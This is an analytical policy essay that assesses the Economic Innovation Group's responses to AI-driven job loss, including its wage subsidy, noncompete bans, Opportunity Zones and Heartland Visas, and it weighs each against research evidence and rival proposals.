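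The target is 80 percent of the national median hourly wage. The median was $20 in 2024, so the target would be $16. A worker whose employer pays $8 would be $8 short of the target and would receive 80 percent of the gap, or $6.40, for a total of $14.40 an hour. Over a full-time year of 2,000 hours, this would cost taxpayers $12,800. A worker on $12 would receive $3.20 an hour, or $6,400 a year.

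Glasner and Ozimek chose to cover 80 percent of the gap so that workers would still gain from raises. If the subsidy covered the whole gap, a worker would take home $16 whether the employer paid $8 or $11. Under their formula, a raise from $8 to $11 increases total pay from $14.40 to $15.

That is still a small reward for a $3 raise. A worker whose employer-paid wage doubled from $8 to $16 would take home only 11 percent more. EIG's *How to end low-wage work forever, Part 2*, which answers readers' questions, denies that this amounts to a higher effective marginal tax rate, since working more hours carries no penalty. That is a real advantage, but the effect on raises is much the same as an 80 percent tax. It also fits poorly with EIG's enthusiasm for dynamism, because low-paid workers would gain less from moving to a better job.

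Employers would have a matching incentive to pay less. An employer that cut a wage from $10 to $8 would save $2 an hour, while the worker would lose only 40 cents. EIG replies that firms would still have to compete for staff, and that even where the employer's part of the wage fell, total pay would be higher than it is today. Both points are plausible, but how much of the subsidy would go to employers in practice is an empirical question that Glasner lists as still open.

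Only jobs that pay at least $7.25 an hour, the federal minimum wage, would qualify. Glasner and Ozimek say this makes fake jobs unprofitable, because the employer must pay more than the largest possible subsidy, $7 an hour. But this works only if the worker keeps the wage, so the program would also need audits. Otherwise, a worker with a fake job could receive $14.25 an hour, the $7.25 wage plus the $7 subsidy, and secretly hand back $10. Before taxes, the employer would gain $2.75 an hour and the worker $4.25.

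It would also need better payroll data than the government now collects. EIG suggests that employers could join voluntarily through their payroll software, or that states could improve the wage records they keep for unemployment insurance. The voluntary route would be faster but would favor large firms at first. Both plans would leave gig workers for later.

The proposal gives no total cost, though Glasner built a wage subsidy simulator to estimate it from survey data. About 21 million workers earn less than $16 an hour. If all of them earned $12 and worked full-time, the subsidy would cost roughly $134 billion a year. The actual cost would be lower because many work part-time. The proposal compares its $12,800 subsidy for a worker earning $8 an hour with at least $154,000 for each job created by strengthening rules that make federal agencies buy American goods. This comparison is misleading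 because most people who received the subsidy would already have jobs. If a $134 billion program drew a million more people into work, it would cost $134,000 for each of them. The program would also raise the pay of the other 20 million, which is a good but separate reason to spend the money.

Evidence on whether the subsidy would draw people into work comes mostly from the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), an annual payment to low-income workers. It has brought many single mothers into jobs but has had little effect on workers without children. Glasner and Ozimek think this is partly because childless workers receive very little and the money comes only once a year. They may be right, but the EITC's record can't show whether larger payments in every paycheck would bring jobless men back to work. *Economic Strategy for Higher Wages and Expanded Labor Participation*, an earlier paper, treated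 a larger EITC for childless workers and a wage subsidy paid through employers as alternatives.

### Noncompetes

EIG also wants to ban most noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining or starting a rival firm for a period after they leave a job. It has supported the Workforce Mobility Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would ban most of them nationwide. A ban would cost the government almost nothing and would help workers with or without AI. It might also speed the spread of AI, because employees who change firms take what they know with them.

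The evidence that banning noncompetes raises pay and job mobility is fairly good. Oregon banned them for most hourly workers in 2008. Michael Lipsitz and Evan Starr found that hourly wages then rose by 2 to 3 percent on average and that people changed jobs more often. When Hawaii banned noncompetes for technology workers in 2015, Starr and other colleagues found that job moves rose by 11 percent and the pay of new hires by 4 percent. The evidence on startups is more mixed. Strict enforcement of noncompetes seems to discourage employees from founding competitors, but the firms they do found tend to start out larger.

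The Federal Trade Commission issued a nationwide ban on noncompetes in April 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. That left the matter largely to the states. California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma prohibit nearly all noncompetes for employees, and some other states prohibit them only for lower-paid workers or certain professions. Since many of the leading AI labs are in California, a national ban would probably do little to reduce concentration among them.

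### Insurance for people who lose their jobs

EIG does not seem to have proposed wage insurance or changes to unemployment insurance for workers displaced by AI. Neither topic appears in the titles of its 2025 newsletter posts. It mentions unemployment insurance in its answers on the wage subsidy, but only as a source of payroll data. Glasner and Ozimek say retraining may help "on the margins" but would be hard to expand if AI's effects were large.

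EIG has published an argument for doing more to help workers adjust by an outsider, the Harvard economist Jason Furman. In *Policies for the future of work should be based on its past and present* (2024), he agrees that steering is unrealistic and would probably produce less technology, not better technology. But he points out that the United States ranks near the bottom of rich countries for employment among people aged 25 to 54, even though it has some of the most flexible labor markets, with low minimum wages, weak unions and light regulation. He thinks one reason may be that it does too little to prepare people for jobs and connect them to employers. The United States spends only 0.1 percent of GDP on such programs, and Denmark spends roughly 20 times that share. The comparison suggests that making American labor markets still more flexible, as a noncompete ban would, is unlikely to be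 enough. It can't prove that more spending would raise employment, however, and Furman calls the record of job training mixed.

Furman also favors wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paying new job. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* proposes it for older workers displaced by AI. In an example from Brookings' *Wage insurance* (2016), the program covers half the lost earnings, up to $200 a week. The table compares that example with EIG's subsidy for people who work 40 hours a week when employed.

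| Worker's situation | EIG subsidy per week | Wage insurance per week |
|---|---|---|
| Has always earned $400 a week | $192 | $0 |
| Falls from $800 to $400 a week | $192 | $200 |
| Falls from $1,600 to $800 a week | $0 | $200 |
| Loses a job and is still looking | $0 | $0 |

The subsidy is better for people whose pay was always low, while wage insurance is better for an office worker whose pay falls by half but stays above $16 an hour. Much of the concern about AI is for office workers, and the subsidy as designed would miss many of them. Congress could raise the target wage, as Glasner and Ozimek suggest, but the cost would rise quickly because many more workers would qualify.

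Neither program pays people without jobs, though the subsidy could help some of them find work. Someone who refuses to work for less than $10 an hour might accept an $8 job that pays $14.40 with the subsidy, which would let employers fill jobs they could not fill before. But this requires an employer who thinks the work is worth at least $7.25 an hour. Ozimek acknowledges that a subsidy would work only if some demand for human work remained, and he relies on people's preference for human service to provide it. Even if he is right in the long run, people will need money while they look for work.

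Unemployment insurance is the obvious way to help workers adjust. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes the case that it already operates in every state and pays people who lose their jobs whatever the cause, so nobody has to predict which occupations AI will hit. The National Employment Law Project's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) warns against adding a separate AI program, as Congress added a patchwork of programs during the pandemic, and calls for reforming the existing system instead.

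Unemployment insurance has serious gaps. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims in 2026 were not rising along with unemployment, a sign that benefits are not reaching many people who need them. The insurance also does little for graduates who have never held a job. EIG's subsidy would at least help those who take low-paid jobs.

Several rival plans share EIG's view that policy shouldn't wait for certainty. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from November 2026, argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers now. Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, which Brookings published that autumn, includes cost estimates, which EIG's original essay on the wage subsidy left for later. The Brookings framework from June is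 much broader, combining "brakes" on automation, "steers" toward better uses of AI, "buffers" such as unemployment insurance, and "shifts" such as a shorter work week or public wealth funds. It also questions relying on retraining, which doesn't by itself create good jobs. Its breadth is useful if AI harms different workers in different ways, but the framework leaves open which measures to fund first.

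### Who would pay

Ozimek argues that if AI makes the country much richer, the same growth will pay for redistribution, so spreading income around is "a political challenge, not a policy or economic challenge". A reader replied that even the modest redistribution the United States does now meets vicious opposition. Furman also sees politics as the main limit on redistribution, especially when it comes to taxes.

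A wage subsidy probably has better prospects than a general cash payment because it rewards work. The conservative writer Oren Cass and the Republican senator Josh Hawley have proposed versions of it, and the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute proposed a related tax credit during the pandemic. It is harder to agree on who should pay for the benefit, and Glasner and Ozimek don't name a tax to fund it. Third Way would have technology owners and other owners of capital pay.

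The choice of tax would matter more if AI shifted income from wages to profits, a possibility that Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) consider in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* The United States taxes labor more heavily than capital, so revenue might then grow more slowly than the economy. Whether growth would cover the cost, as Ozimek is confident it would, therefore depends partly on Congress's willingness to tax capital more. Congress could probably pay for a modest subsidy for low-paid workers without doing so, but not for one large enough to replace lost middle-class incomes.

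## Helping places as well as people

EIG's wage subsidy and noncompete ban would help people wherever they live. But new jobs may appear far from the ones that disappear, and Americans move less than they used to. Lettieri (2021) told Congress that about half of counties were losing population. EIG therefore wants policies for struggling places too.

People who stay in a shrinking town can lose out even if they keep their own jobs. Lettieri, O'Brien and Ozimek (2024), in *Heartland Visas*, describe how decline leads to further decline. With fewer customers and workers, fewer firms start. Home values, sales and tax revenue fall, but the town still owes pensions it promised when it was larger. It then cuts services, which gives more people a reason to leave.

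Lost jobs are only part of the reason counties lose population. The Upjohn Institute's *Birth rates fall but good planning can help counties handle population declines* reports that the median county would have had 33 percent more people in 2019 if birth rates had stayed at their 1970 levels. Lower birth rates limit what new jobs alone could do, but they strengthen the case for immigration.

In April 2026 EIG used a 2022 survey of 2,005 people to check whether residents notice local decline. In counties that had shrunk between 2010 and 2020, 18 percent called population loss a major local problem, compared with 10 percent in growing counties. Including people who called it a minor problem raises the shares to 54 and 34 percent. Residents of shrinking counties also complained more about vacant buildings, poor public services and a lack of new businesses. These answers fit EIG's account of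 decline, but they don't establish which problem caused which.

Some places recover from large shocks. Lettieri and colleagues cite research by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson on the areas most exposed to Chinese imports. Raleigh, North Carolina, lost 35 percent of its manufacturing jobs between 2001 and 2010, but its median household income is now in the top tenth of metropolitan areas. San Jose and Austin were also among the hardest hit. Autor and his coauthors think such places recovered partly because they had many college graduates. EIG infers that struggling regions need more skilled people and new firms. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because these cities had other advantages that newcomers might not bring.

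### Opportunity Zones in dollars

Opportunity Zones were EIG's idea, and Congress adopted them in 2017. State governors chose 8,764 census tracts, nearly all of them low-income, where investors could get a break on capital gains tax. In 2025 Congress made the program permanent and changed some of its terms, effective January 2027.

Suppose an investor sells shares in 2027 at a profit of $1 million. At a tax rate of 20 percent, she would normally owe $200,000. She puts the whole profit into an Opportunity Fund within 180 days, and the fund must keep at least 90 percent of its assets in zone property or businesses. She owes nothing on the profit until 2032, when the law exempts 10 percent of it, so she pays $180,000. If she holds the investment for at least ten years and it doubles to $2 million, she pays no tax on the $1 million gain, which saves her another $200,000.

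The table shows how the terms for a $1 million investment vary with its date and place, using the rules in *Opportunity Zones* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress.

| Investment | Original gain becomes taxable | Tax on original gain | Tax on growth after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 2019 | 2026 | $170,000 | $0 |
| Made in 2024 | 2026 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Made in 2027 | 2032 | $180,000 | $0 |
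| Made in 2027, rural zone | 2032 | $140,000 | $0 |

Under the original law, the benefit shrank as 2026 approached, and fund managers told GAO that this made it harder to raise money. The new law gives investors a five-year deferral whenever they invest. It also lowers the amount a fund must spend on renovating buildings in rural zones. A fund that buys a building worth $250,000, not counting the land, must normally spend more than $250,000 improving it, but in a rural zone $125,000 is enough.

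Governors will now choose new zones every ten years from about a quarter fewer eligible tracts. The income limit falls from 80 to 70 percent of the local median, and tracts can no longer qualify just by bordering a poor one. About 31 percent of existing zones would not qualify again. The IRS expected to identify the new zones before January 1, 2027. Sources differ on when the old zones end. Brookings' *How did the One Big Beautiful Bill Act change Opportunity Zones?* gives the end of 2026, while EY (2026), summarizing an IRS notice, says most keep their designation through 2028. Congress's tax staff estimated that the 2025 changes would cost $40.9 billion through 2034.

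The design's main weakness is that the reward rises with profit. If the investment in the example only held its value, the investor would save $20,000 and gain from the delay. If it tripled, she would save $420,000. Corinth and Feldman (2024) object in *Are Opportunity Zones an Effective Place-Based Policy?* that the largest benefits therefore go to investments that would have happened anyway.

### More homes, but little sign of gains for residents

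Opportunity Funds, which invest in the zones, held more than $108 billion at the end of 2024. EIG's *OZs Caused a Surge in Housing Supply* (2026) uses quarterly counts of postal addresses to estimate that the program had added about 416,000 homes by early 2025, or 47.5 per zone, and that housing in the zones grew 70 percent more than it otherwise would have. EIG also looked for losses within five kilometers of the zones and concluded that about 97 of every 100 added homes were a net gain.

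The estimate depends on what would have happened without the program. If governors picked tracts where developers already had plans, building would speed up after 2018 even if the tax break did nothing. EIG tried several statistical methods and found a large effect with each, but methods that rely on past construction can miss projects that were planned but not yet started.

Three Federal Reserve economists, Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein (2026), had data on those plans. *CRE Development Potential and the Selection of Opportunity Zones* uses records of commercial projects, including apartment buildings, from the time an architect starts work. Zones had 0.47 more construction projects each than other eligible tracts, but the gap fell to 0.17 once the economists accounted for earlier plans. Using their full model, which also allows for development potential the records don't capture, they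 estimate that the program increased construction by about 12 percent. A simpler method gives an estimate of 13 to 16 percent for apartment buildings alone.

These figures aren't directly comparable with EIG's. Glancy and colleagues count projects, not homes, so they would miss an effect that came from larger buildings. They also leave out single-family houses, but that probably explains little of the difference. *Opportunity Zones 2.0*, a presentation for EIG by Lyons and Fikri (2026), lists single-family homes among the things that "did not work" in the first round. EIG's numbers imply that the zones added about a million homes in all. If the program raised housing growth by 13 to 16 percent, it would account for roughly 115,000 to 140,000 of them, which is still a real gain but only about a third of what EIG claims.

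One estimate puts the tax revenue lost from 2020 to 2024 at $8.2 billion. That is about $20,000 per extra home using EIG's figures, or $60,000 to $70,000 using the lower estimates. Both costs will rise, because investors can't claim the tax-free growth until 2028 at the earliest.

The evidence on jobs is less favorable. Freedman, Kouchekinia and Neumark (2025), in *Understanding the Employment Effects of Opportunity Zones*, compared zones with similar eligible tracts that governors had not chosen, using survey data through 2023 and administrative job records. Businesses in the zones added jobs, but losses in nearby low-income tracts offset a large share of the gain. More zone residents eventually had jobs too, but those jobs were outside the zones and probably belonged to people who had recently moved in. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the study, *Employment Outcomes in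 Opportunity Zones* (2026), puts the effect on employment among low-income residents at about −2 percent by 2021–2023. Some may have lost work, or poorer residents may have moved away.

Lettieri, Ozimek and Glasner reply that housing comes first and that jobs and lower poverty may take longer. They also defend investment in poor neighborhoods that were already improving, because lasting recoveries are rare. Of the tracts with poverty rates of at least 30 percent in 1980, only 14 percent had rates of 20 percent or less nearly four decades later. It makes sense to help a neighborhood that has begun to recover, but the objection remains that some of the investment would have come without a tax break.

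In GAO's 2025 survey, 29 of 54 states and territories were also unsure of the program's overall effect, and 11 called it positive, down from 20 in 2020. The 2025 law requires funds to report what they invest in, and from 2031 the Treasury must report on outcomes such as jobs and poverty.

About three quarters of the money invested in the zones through 2022 went into real estate, which may be the most disappointing result for an organization so concerned with startups. More apartments help in a housing shortage, but they don't give displaced workers a new employer. Lyons and Fikri also list venture-style investment, direct investment in small businesses and widespread rural investment among the zones' failures.

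### The Heartland Visa

EIG's other main proposal, the Heartland Visa, would bring in people instead of capital. It would let skilled immigrants live in counties that need them and offer the most successful a faster route to permanent residency.

A county would normally qualify if two conditions held:

- Both its total population and its population aged 25 to 54 grew by less than 0.5 percent between 2010 and 2020.
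- Its median home value is below the national median, a sign that it has room for newcomers.

A county whose total population grew by up to 5 percent could also qualify if it met the other tests and its population had peaked before 1980. This would include old industrial areas such as Pittsburgh. More than 1,700 counties, with 58 million people, would be eligible.

Each county could choose every year whether to take part, and participating counties in a state or group of states would form a region. Every quarter, each region would receive visas in proportion to its population and give them to the applicants with the most points. Salary would count most, with extra points for being young, having studied at a nearby college and having a remote job to bring along.

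Each visa would last three years and could be renewed once. Holders would have to live in the region but could work for any employer or start a business, as long as they earned at least the minimum they had needed to qualify. Those whose income averaged at least the 75th percentile for their age group could then apply for a green card without an employer's sponsorship. The 75th percentile across all ages was a little over $80,000 in 2022.

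Lettieri and colleagues expect these immigrants to spend money locally, start firms that compete for workers and pay more in taxes than they cost. They cite an estimate that an immigrant with a bachelor's degree improves state and local finances by $105,000 over 75 years. The proposed minimum of 100,000 visas a year would equal only 0.17 percent of the eligible counties' population, so even a successful program would work slowly. After five years, 85 percent of immigrants in a similar Canadian program were still in the province that sponsored them. But a province is much larger than most American counties. Visa holders could settle anywhere in their region, and many might choose its strongest city over the counties losing people fastest.

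Local consent would make the program more legitimate but could keep it out of the places that need it most. In EIG's survey, 61 percent of people in shrinking counties supported high-skilled immigration, compared with 71 percent in growing ones. The gap in support for immigration remained after EIG accounted for politics, education and whether people lived in a city. Majority support in shrinking counties is encouraging, but it is easier to approve of skilled immigration in general than to vote to bring it to your own county.

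In 2024, Senators Todd Young and Joe Manchin introduced a bill based on EIG's proposal. A separate July 2026 bill from Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly would let states sponsor foreign workers, with a baseline of 5,000 visas per state, according to its *Bill Summary*.

### How well the agenda fits AI

EIG has said little about how its policies for places would help with AI. *Why Place Matters More Than Ever*, EIG's account of its October 2025 conference, suggests that AI could be the biggest technological shock ever to hit an economy with an aging population and so little dynamism. It also mentions the hope that AI might narrow regional divides, but it doesn't offer Opportunity Zones or Heartland Visas as a response. The idea that these policies would help with AI is an inference from EIG's general view that places with more new firms and skilled workers adapt better to any shock.

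The two proposals mostly target places where AI is less likely to take jobs first. Chinese imports hit factory towns, but AI exposure is highest in office work, much of it done by graduates. Only 23 percent of adults in counties eligible for the Heartland Visa have a degree, compared with 36 percent elsewhere, and the gap between Opportunity Zones and the country as a whole is about the same. If job losses follow exposure, they should be larger in educated metropolitan areas such as San Jose, whose house prices alone would make it ineligible for the visa.

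Those areas recovered from import competition partly because they had so many graduates. AI could reduce the demand for what graduates know, so that recovery is weaker evidence that they would recover again. But large cities also have many employers. A small city that depends on one call center or insurance office could suffer more from the same number of lost jobs, so helping it would make more sense than helping San Jose.

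Neither program would reach such a city quickly. Governors choose Opportunity Zones once a decade using income and poverty data, so a middle-income area hurt by AI in 2029 might have to wait until 2037. A place's eligibility for the Heartland Visa would depend on its population change over a decade. The visa would also favor applicants with high salaries and remote jobs, many of whom would do office work that is exposed to AI.

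### Aid to people or aid to places

Many economists would rather help people directly and let them decide where to live. A subsidy for a poor neighborhood may raise rents or go to developers and newcomers, while poor people elsewhere get nothing. Glaeser (2021), in *Place-Based Policies in the 21st Century*, accepts that where people live affects others, for example through congestion and shared knowledge, but doubts that economists will ever know enough to say which places policy should favor.

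Furman told EIG's conference that a real problem isn't enough to justify a program, and that he feared most place-based policies cost more than they deliver. He advised politicians to admit when they are giving up some growth for regional fairness. Lettieri answered that he would rather try to help communities through a difficult period than deal with the damage afterward. This supports acting early, but it doesn't show that a particular program works.

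EIG's better argument is about the services that people share. A wage subsidy can raise a nurse's aide's pay, but it can't keep the local hospital open if too few patients remain. Moving isn't always a good answer either, since each person who leaves makes those services harder to maintain for those who stay.

Aid to people would also help poor places. EIG's proposed wage subsidy uses the same target wage nationwide, so a worker earning $10 an hour would receive an extra $4.80 an hour anywhere in the country. Low-wage regions have more such workers. Unlike an Opportunity Zone, the subsidy would go directly to existing residents and follow them if they moved. The Heartland Visa could do more for a town's tax base and services, but no American county has tried it.
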